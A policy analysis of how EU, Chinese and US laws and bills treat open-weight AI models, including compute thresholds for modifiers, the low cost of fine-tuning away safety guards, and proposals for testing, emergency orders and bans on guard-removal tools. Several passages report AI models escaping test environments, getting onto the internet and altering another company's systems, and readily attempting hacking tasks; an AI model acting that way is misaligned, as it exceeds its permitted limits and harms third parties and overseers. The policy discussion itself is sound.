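The European Commission lists 21 full signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, all of which have published weights. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta isn't on the list, and neither are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, the Chinese developers of many leading open-weight models. The AI Act still binds these companies if they supply models in the EU, but they have to show by other means that they comply. The Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

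A developer can also exclude the EU market in clear terms. If a European company then builds the model into a product, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties. The exclusion protects the developer from the Act, but it doesn't stop anyone in Europe from downloading the weights.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

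Developers don't always publish that figure. If the modifier doesn't know it and can't estimate it, the guidelines provide two replacements:

- For a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens shows how far guard removal falls below these levels. A million tokens is a generous allowance for this work. By the rule for training effort, the work takes:

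6 × 70 billion × 1 million = 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP

The table compares this with three possible thresholds. The first uses Apertus-70B, the Swiss model whose training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Original model | Threshold for becoming a provider | Threshold ÷ computing for guard removal |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B, training effort known | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 million |
| Systemic-risk model, training effort unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 million |
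| Other general-purpose model, training effort unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 79,000 |

To reach the threshold for a systemic-risk model, someone would have to train the 70-billion-parameter model on about 8 trillion tokens, more than half the amount DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Reaching even the lowest threshold in the table would cost about $56,000 in computing at DeepSeek's reported prices, whereas researchers have removed guards in tests for less than $200.

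Teaching a model dangerous material that the developer filtered out would also stay below the criterion. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the longest attempt to teach a model the filtered-out biology used about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and a third of the compute used for the original training was about 600 times that.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion, which it designed mainly for larger modifications in the future. It also wanted to spare the many businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes. A lower threshold would burden them without solving the problem, because the amount of computing used does not indicate a modification's purpose. Adapting a model to legal contracts can take more computing than removing its guards.

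### Could removing guards count as a change in systemic risk?

Some people who remove guards arguably count as providers. The computing criterion is only an indication, and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. Removing the guards from a very capable model could make it much easier to misuse. On this reading, someone who removes them could become the provider after a few minutes of fine-tuning.

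The European Commission doesn't seem to read the rule this way. Its *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, namely when they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Winning this argument might not achieve much, because many people who publish unguarded copies do so as individuals, often under an invented name, and may not be engaged in a commercial activity. Someone who removes guards for private use and never supplies the model to anyone isn't putting it on the market.

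For systemic-risk models, the guidelines suggest that responsibility lies with the original developer instead. They justify the one-third criterion partly by saying that a developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. A developer can easily foresee that someone will remove the guards from a published model, so it should include this in its risk assessment before release. For models below the systemic-risk level, these rules require neither the developer nor the person who removes the guards to assess the danger.

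### What the EU has enforced so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand information, test a model and order its provider to reduce the risks. It can also have a model recalled or, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, restrict its availability. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

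The €15 million maximum would apply to smaller developers such as Z.ai, because 3% of the company's 2025 revenue of $106 million would be only about $3 million. A recall would be less effective, because it wouldn't reach copies that people had already downloaded.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their safety duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists the subjects as security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. Developers of open-weight models can't do that monitoring on copies that people run privately.

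Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received the safety questions and about 20 had received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among them. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) confirms that the Commission contacted several Chinese companies, but neither report names the Chinese companies. Some may develop open-weight models, and it isn't clear whether the Commission asked them about safety or only about copyright.

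The next steps have concerned attacks by AI agents during tests rather than the release of weights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In early December, *EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten*, a German summary of a Bloomberg report, described plans to formally investigate both companies, though the investigations might not begin until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. There was no publicly known investigation, recall or fine over published weights.

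The AI Office may also struggle to check what companies tell it. Uuk summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, which argues that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and test results. This matters for open-weight models too, because a developer just below 10^25 FLOP has an obvious reason to choose a low estimate.

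Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by one of those groups, Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The group campaigns for stricter enforcement, but its concern is reasonable because testing advanced models requires scarce specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

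### China regulates public services more than weights

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued them in July 2023. They cover services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including services that other companies access through a programming interface. They don't apply to companies and research institutions that develop or use AI without offering it to the public there.

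Article 4 prohibits content that threatens state power or national security, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent or obscene, among other things. Services must also uphold "core socialist values". If a service produces illegal content, its provider must stop it, correct the model (for example, through further training) and report the matter to the authorities. If a user does something illegal with the service, the provider must restrict or cut off that user's access and keep records.

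A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, this covers general-purpose chatbots. In 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that sets out how providers should test their models. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought not to answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it ought to answer. In a broader test, at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable.

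Unlike the EU's basic duties, these tests make safety training a practical condition for launching a public chatbot. But most of the risks in the document concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and people's rights, rather than help with hacking or biological weapons. That may partly explain why GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both from Chinese developers, attempted hacking tasks so readily in CAISI's tests.

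### Do the Chinese rules reach published weights?

The Interim Measures define a provider as a person or organisation that uses generative AI to provide a service. Running a chatbot clearly fits that definition, but uploading weights for others to run may not, especially if they are hosted on a foreign website and the users are abroad.

China's older 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or AI-altered media) may apply more broadly, because they also put duties on those who give technical support to deep synthesis services. Anyone who supplies models that can generate or edit faces and voices must carry out a security assessment. A regulator could argue that publishing the weights of an image or voice model counts as supplying such a tool, though the argument would be weaker for a model that only writes text.

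The service rules still affect weights indirectly. Companies such as DeepSeek run public chatbots and publish the weights of models from the same family, so those weights probably reflect some of the safety training done for the Chinese market, though users can remove it.

A company that wanted to run an unguarded copy as a public service in China would have to follow the rules itself. Under the 2024 technical document, providers who build on another company's base model should choose one registered with the authorities, and the finished service would have to pass the refusal tests. A person who runs such a copy at home isn't offering a service, so the Interim Measures don't apply to them, although ordinary criminal law still covers what they do with it.

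### Official policy on open models in China

The same standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It treats open models as a source of risk because flaws in a widely used base model can spread to models built on it, and because criminals can adapt published models for harmful purposes. The framework is guidance, so it doesn't create an offence or a licensing system for weights, and it doesn't call for an end to open releases.

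Other government policy favours openness. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for spreading AI through the economy. The plan supports open-source communities and the sharing of models and tools. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added a general article on AI. The article supports research and provides for stronger ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but sets no conditions for publishing weights.

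Chinese developers continued to release leading models after the amendment took effect, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so no general ban on open releases can have been in force by July 2026. The government could still restrict a particular company informally, since it has considerable influence over Chinese technology firms and can sometimes use it without a published rule.

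## What do American laws and pending bills say about releasing weights?

No American AI safety law forbids a developer to publish a model's weights. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers disclose how they handle extreme risks, and the federal government reviews some models before release if the developer agrees. Several bills in Congress would let the government block a release, but they would do much less about a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

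### Two decisions in 2024

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, tried to judge the marginal risks and benefits and reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time. It didn't rule out future restrictions.

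The NTIA recommended monitoring instead. The government would collect evidence about what models can do, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if the risks grew, possibly by limiting access to weights. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 closely resemble the monitoring the NTIA recommended. The government doesn't seem to have published any test result that would trigger a restriction.

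In August 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, and take reasonable care to prevent that. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill would have prohibited the developer from releasing the model.

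The bill would have assigned responsibility for altered copies of a model based on how much computing power was used to alter them. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and spending more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model, with a developer's duties. Otherwise, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent altered copies from causing critical harm.

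Removing the guards from a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 70 million times less computing than the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, so the original developer would have had to plan for someone removing them. Critics argued that this requirement would discourage companies from publishing weights, because they can't control what others do with them.

SB 1047 also required developers to be able to fully shut down the copies of a model they controlled, but not copies on other people's machines.

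Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost, so it could miss small, specialised models that were just as dangerous while imposing strict rules on large models doing harmless work. The bill wouldn't have covered any leading open-weight model of the time. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, less than half the threshold.

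### Three state laws that require disclosure

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but does not ban unsafe releases. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model, and the report must include the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments in each report.

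The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Synthetic child sexual abuse imagery, the clearest harm from modified models so far, falls outside this definition.

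As signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act forbade large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed on condition that legislators amend the law, and the amended version of 27 March 2026 removed the ban, as Cooley explains. Accounts based on the December text therefore overstate what New York requires.

The amendment also removed a provision on distillation. The December version covered models distilled from a more advanced model as well as those that passed the computing threshold themselves, while the final version uses only the 10^26 threshold. The December version might have applied to a fairly cheap open-weight model trained on a leading model's answers, if the developer had also spent enough in total on computing.

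Illinois passed the third law of this kind. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so all three treat open weights in much the same way.

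| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Covers published weights? | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP |
| Covers someone who removes guards? | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |
| Requires guards? | No | No | No |
| Requires an outside audit? | No | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
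| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### How the state laws treat open weights

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Publishing weights fits that description, so the developer has to publish its report by the time it releases the weights.

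Few open-weight models are large enough for this to matter yet. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took just under a tenth of the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models of any kind have passed it. The revenue test excludes more developers from the heavier duties. Z.ai's 2025 revenue, for example, was about a fifth of the required amount.

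Meta is a more likely candidate. It earns far more than $500 million a year and plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). If training that model took more than 10^26 FLOP, California law would require Meta to publish a report and an assessment of catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring reads all three laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is located.

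The laws almost never cover people who remove guards. They count fine-tuning towards the 10^26 total, and Cooley advises companies that modify these models to check whether they are covered. But SB 53 applies to a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing for training, and removing guards takes a tiny fraction of it. If a court did treat such a person as a developer, they would usually have to file only the basic report, since very few people who remove guards earn $500 million a year.

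The laws don't require guards either. A large developer must describe its precautions and follow that plan. If it promised guards that survive fine-tuning and then published a model without such guards, it could be breaking the law. A developer that made no such promise could publish the same model legally. It could state in its plan that people will be able to remove the guards and that it considers the model safe enough without them. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company has complied with its plan, which is easier than judging whether the plan is good enough.

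In the New York State Senate's text of the amended law, the definition doesn't count information that people can already find in a substantially similar form, unless the source is another foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks). A developer can therefore argue that a textbook contains the same instructions, but not that a rival's open-weight model would give them too. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with Chinese open-weight models wouldn't be a sufficient defence by itself. The exception keeps developers from justifying each release only by comparing it with the last one.

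The penalties are small for companies of this size. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $170 million at the price per operation that DeepSeek reported for V3, and California's maximum fine is less than 1 per cent of that. Developers may worry more about bad publicity and private lawsuits. The laws are probably most useful for the information they produce, which legislators could later use to decide whether releases need limits.

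### Federal policy has favoured open weights

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left developers to decide whether to release a model and told agencies to support open-weight models, for example by helping researchers and start-ups get computing power. One reason it gave was that American open-weight models could become the standard that businesses and researchers in other countries build on.

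On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers can let the government examine certain advanced models up to 30 days before release. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. It adds that the order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval of model releases. Federal agencies must develop classified tests to identify which models the review should cover, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

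Later the same month, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from public use, and then lifted the controls. Anthropic could comply because it had not published the weights.

By August, the voluntary review apparently excluded open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, reports that the exclusion seems to cover Chinese models as well as American ones. The details are uncertain because the administration has kept most of the programme secret. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group. Both had been opposing officials' suggestions that the government might restrict Chinese open-weight models.

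MacCarthy considers the exclusion a mistake. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the next version's weights, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the same tests. Researchers have also reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, escaped from its test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

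Opponents of including open-weight models reply that tests are pointless when anyone can remove the guards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can strip the guards from some closed models too. That is true, but the company hosting a closed model can cut off access to the altered version. The stronger reply is that testers could remove the guards first and then measure what the model can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

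Excluding open-weight models leaves out the releases for which early testing matters most, since the developer can't withdraw the weights later.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed proposal for a binding federal law is the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the bill on 23 July 2026. Obernolte, a Republican, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as the state laws and a similar definition of catastrophic risk, but its definition also covers help with cyber weapons.

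The bill gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how a company deploys a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. If a company first offered a model through its own website and published the weights six months later, it would have to publish a new report for the second release, even if the weights were unchanged. That makes sense because the downloaded model comes without the safeguards around the hosted version.

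The bill sets three levels of duty:

- Every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP would publish a report on each new or substantially modified model and tell the government about serious incidents.
- A large developer would also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit. Over the previous three years, it must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had more than $50 million in revenue.
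- A very large developer would also hire a licensed independent organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate. The figures for this level are $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue.

A spending test fits open-weight developers better than the states' revenue test, because many of them spend far more than they earn. Z.ai's revenue is already high enough for the second level, and its spending could reach $1 billion over three years if it keeps growing. But the bill would apply to the company only if it also trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Arcee AI would be far below both limits.

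For very large developers, the licensed organisation would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Supporters of open weights could count cheaper access, research and competition among the benefits. The bill therefore doesn't treat publishing a powerful model as wrong in itself, and it sets no minimum strength for guards. Two assessors who valued those benefits differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same release.

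A developer may publish its report at the same time as the weights, so an official who found a serious danger in the report would be too late to stop the release. Very large developers would also have an assessor, who would report at least every six months and have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. That could give the government some warning before a release by Meta or Google, but smaller developers wouldn't have an assessor.

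The bill's incident rules could also require some developers of open-weight models to report the removal of safety guards. The bill counts any unauthorised modification of a model's weights as a serious incident, whereas the state laws count it only if it leads to death or injury. Most open licences allow people to change a model, so removing its guards would usually be authorised. But if a licence forbade this, the developer might have to report, within 72 hours, every case it learned about. The rule is probably aimed at theft and sabotage, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions only access to weights and their theft.

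### Emergency orders and copies already in circulation

The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary decision and issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
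2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.
4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

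Such an order could work well before publication, when only the developer and perhaps a few testers have copies. Breaking it could cost $10 million a day, and a person who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The order would be much less effective after publication. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would also cover fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model, and even later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. A stranger who had downloaded the weights months earlier and removed the guards probably wouldn't be bound, even though the order covered the altered model, because they wouldn't be acting together with the developer.

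Hugging Face's position would be less clear. If it knew about the order and kept the developer's own page online, a court might decide that it was acting together with the developer. This would be harder to argue for altered copies that unrelated users had posted.

A developer might also cite the spread of copies to get the order lifted. The Secretary must end a restriction if the developer's conduct would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could argue that one more download page adds no risk when thousands of copies already exist. The government could answer that closing the main source still slows the spread and keeps casual users from getting the weights, but this argument would weaken each week.

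The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government couldn't stop a release in time with an emergency order, it couldn't use another power against the developer because of that risk. Ordering Hugging Face to remove the model might also be unlawful, because it would limit the developer's deployment.

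The law would also become less effective over time, because the Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 FLOP threshold but not lower it. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A developer could then publish a model as capable as today's largest without coming under the law, and Congress would have to act again to lower the threshold.

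### What would happen to state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. States could still regulate how people use AI and pass laws to protect children from sexual exploitation, including laws against abuse imagery.

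The bill's wording seems to leave room for stricter state laws on release. A state couldn't require a developer to get outside approval before publishing weights, because the bill lists such approvals under audits. But a law that simply forbade the release of unsafe weights doesn't clearly belong to any of the three areas. The bill could thus block the states' mild disclosure laws but allow a ban like the one in SB 1047, which its drafters probably didn't intend.

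The bill's text may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

### Bills that would block a release

In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would give the government more direct control over releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on their talks. Developers would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators had not published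 a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

A block would stop an open-weight model before its release if the government had seen the model early enough. The duty of care could also matter after release, because a court could examine whether the developer had prepared for someone removing the model's safety guards. But Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies with models advanced enough for the bill to cover. Most developers of open-weight models might therefore be exempt, at least until their models became that advanced.

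Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced an earlier bill in the Senate in September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over weights, code and training data on request. Developers who didn't comply couldn't deploy their models, and the bill explicitly counts open-source release as deployment.

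That condition requires a developer to take part in the programme but not to pass a test, so a developer that handed over everything could apparently publish a model that had done badly. The government would at least know about the model before its release, and defenders could use that time to prepare. The bill also makes the definition of a covered model hard to update, because the Energy Secretary could propose a new one but Congress would have to approve it.

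The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would impose a much broader ban. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

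The ban's reach would depend on its definition of superintelligence. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban might apply to models already public, such as Kimi K3, given its results in hacking tests. If a model had to meet every criterion, probably no published model would qualify. Either way, a ban on release couldn't remove copies people already have.

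Lau, Frame and Lennett report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for mandatory third-party testing in response to the June order. The effect on open-weight models would depend on whether testers removed the guards first and whether a bad result could stop publication.

### Shutdown and liability

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The companies would have to build the technical means to do so.

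A company can do that for a model on its own servers but not for copies on other people's computers. If the duty covered every copy, no developer could comply after publishing a covered model's weights, so the bill would in effect ban open release. If it covered only copies the developer controls, as SB 1047 did, open-weight models would be largely unaffected. The exact wording would therefore matter more to open-weight developers than to companies with closed models.

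The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Effect before weights are published | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | New risk report; an emergency order could stop publication | An order could cover altered copies but would bind few of the people who hold them |
| Senate draft | The government could block release | No known power over copies; the developer's duty of care might still matter in court |
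| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No release unless the developer takes part in federal testing | None, though the government could study the weights |
| Sanders–Casar bill | No release of superintelligent AI; a pause in advanced development | A release ban couldn't withdraw them |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Could amount to a ban if it covered every copy | The developer has no means of shutting them down |
| Amodei's proposal | Compulsory testing by third parties | None from testing alone |

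Two other bills would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) over hacking by those agents. Crowell & Moring reports that Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy have proposed one, and Trahan the other. A lawsuit doesn't require anyone to recall the weights, so liability could still influence a developer long after publication.

Its effect would depend on who counts as the developer of an agent running on an altered model. If the original company had to pay for attacks by unguarded copies, it might delay publication, test the model more thoroughly or keep the weights private. If only the person who altered or ran the model had to pay, victims would often be unable to find that person or recover much money. SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible unless the later changes were very large.

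## Can removing guards, or supplying the tools for it, be made illegal?

Lawmakers can ban the removal of guards, and some have started with models that generate sexual images. The UK has created offences for people who adapt or supply such models, the EU bans AI systems that produce the images, and a bill in the US Senate would ban products promoted for defeating one kind of guard. None of these rules makes it illegal to remove the refusals from a model that only writes text. A ban on doing so would be harder to write, because a security researcher and a criminal may want the same altered model.

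### What the SAFE AI Act would ban

The American bill is the *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, or SAFE AI Act, which Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced as S. 5057 on 21 July 2026. His press release, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), describes a ban on software designed to get around AI safety controls. The bill is much narrower than that, mainly because of two definitions.

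The bill defines an "artificial intelligence model" as one that can generate realistic images or video. This includes a chatbot that also makes pictures, but not a model that only writes text. The bill defines a "technical control" as a measure that prevents a publicly released model from generating child pornography, the term American law uses. A product that removed only other guards, such as those against weapons advice, malware or fake nude pictures of adults, would therefore stay legal.

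The bill would forbid anyone to deliberately make, import or offer to the public a product or service that meets any of these descriptions:

1. Its maker designed it mainly to defeat a technical control, and someone promotes it for that purpose.
2. It has little commercial or expressive use apart from defeating a technical control, and someone promotes it for that purpose.
3. The person, or someone working with them, knowingly markets it for defeating a technical control.

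All three depend on promotion or marketing. Someone who uploaded a removal program with a bland description might escape the ban, even if the program had no other use. A court could treat instructions or sample pictures as promotion, but the bill doesn't settle whether they count.

The ban doesn't cover a person who removes a guard on their own computer, or who possesses a removal tool or an altered model. It may not cover people who share altered models either, because an altered model is the result of removing a guard rather than a product for removing one. A victim's lawyer could argue that this distinction is artificial, since downloading an altered model gives an offender the same thing the tool would have.

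The rest of the bill concerns federal purchasing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop benchmarks for preventing abuse imagery and run a voluntary testing programme. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to stop using an image model if it didn't comply with NIST's guidance, or if a federal court had found that it generated child abuse imagery or intimate images of an identifiable adult without consent. The bill doesn't specify whether a finding about an open-weight model that a third party had altered would also count against the original.

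Agencies could keep using a model that no vendor can fix, such as an open-weight model whose developer has abandoned it. They would have to add their own safeguards and publicly certify that these are sufficient.

### Who could sue, and over what

The ban on removal products has no criminal penalties, and the bill assigns no agency to enforce it. Enforcement depends on lawsuits by three groups: people whose image or likeness appears in child abuse imagery, people injured in certain ways by such imagery, and developers whose controls someone has defeated with a banned product.

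A winning plaintiff could claim either their actual losses plus the violator's profits, or a fixed $50,000. The court could triple the award for a repeat violation within three years, or reduce it if the violator had no reason to know they were breaking the law. It could also order the destruction of a product that the violator still controlled. But victims would have to find the tool's maker, who may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. A developer has more money than victims do to search for the maker, but perhaps less reason to search.

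For companies that publish weights, the bill's liability clause could matter more than its ban. The clause lets people sue if they were injured because a developer failed to use "sufficiently robust" controls to keep their likeness out of abuse imagery. The bill doesn't define that phrase, so a victim could argue that a guard anyone can remove within minutes isn't robust enough, and most guards in published models can be removed that quickly. Anyone who materially modifies a model and then distributes it also counts as a developer, so a person who shared an altered copy might be sued for leaving it with no controls.

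Developers would have a good defense, because the bill lets these people sue but never requires developers to use robust controls, and only a person who violates the Act owes damages. A judge could decide that the clause lets victims sue but gives them no rule to enforce. Another judge could decide that Congress must have meant the clause to have some effect, and use NIST's benchmarks as the standard.

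Damages could be serious for a small company. According to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Internet Watch Foundation found a web page with links to models tuned to the likenesses of 128 named victims. If each victim won $50,000 from the developer of the original model, the developer would owe $6.4 million.

Filtering the training data might not protect the developer. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, quotes Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, on an experiment that removed about 94 per cent of the training images showing a particular subject, such as children. In preliminary results, the model could still generate an image of a child wearing glasses. A model can combine things it has learned separately, so a developer may need to test it to know what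 it can generate.

### What copyright law's ban on similar tools achieved

Warner's bill closely follows section 1201 of American copyright law, which Congress passed in 1998 to protect the digital locks on films, music and software. Section 1201 has almost the same three-part test for banned products and similar lawsuit provisions. However, the first two parts of its test don't require promotion, so a program designed mainly to break a lock is illegal however its maker describes it. Section 1201 also bans breaking some locks in private, and a person who deliberately violates it for profit can go to prison.

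The copyright ban worked best against businesses. In 2004 a federal court ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its DVD-copying software, and the company closed within months. Free software was much harder to suppress. In 2000 another court ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to take down DeCSS, a short program that unlocked DVDs. The magazine lost its appeal, but by then people around the world had copied the program, and DVD-copying software remained easy to find.

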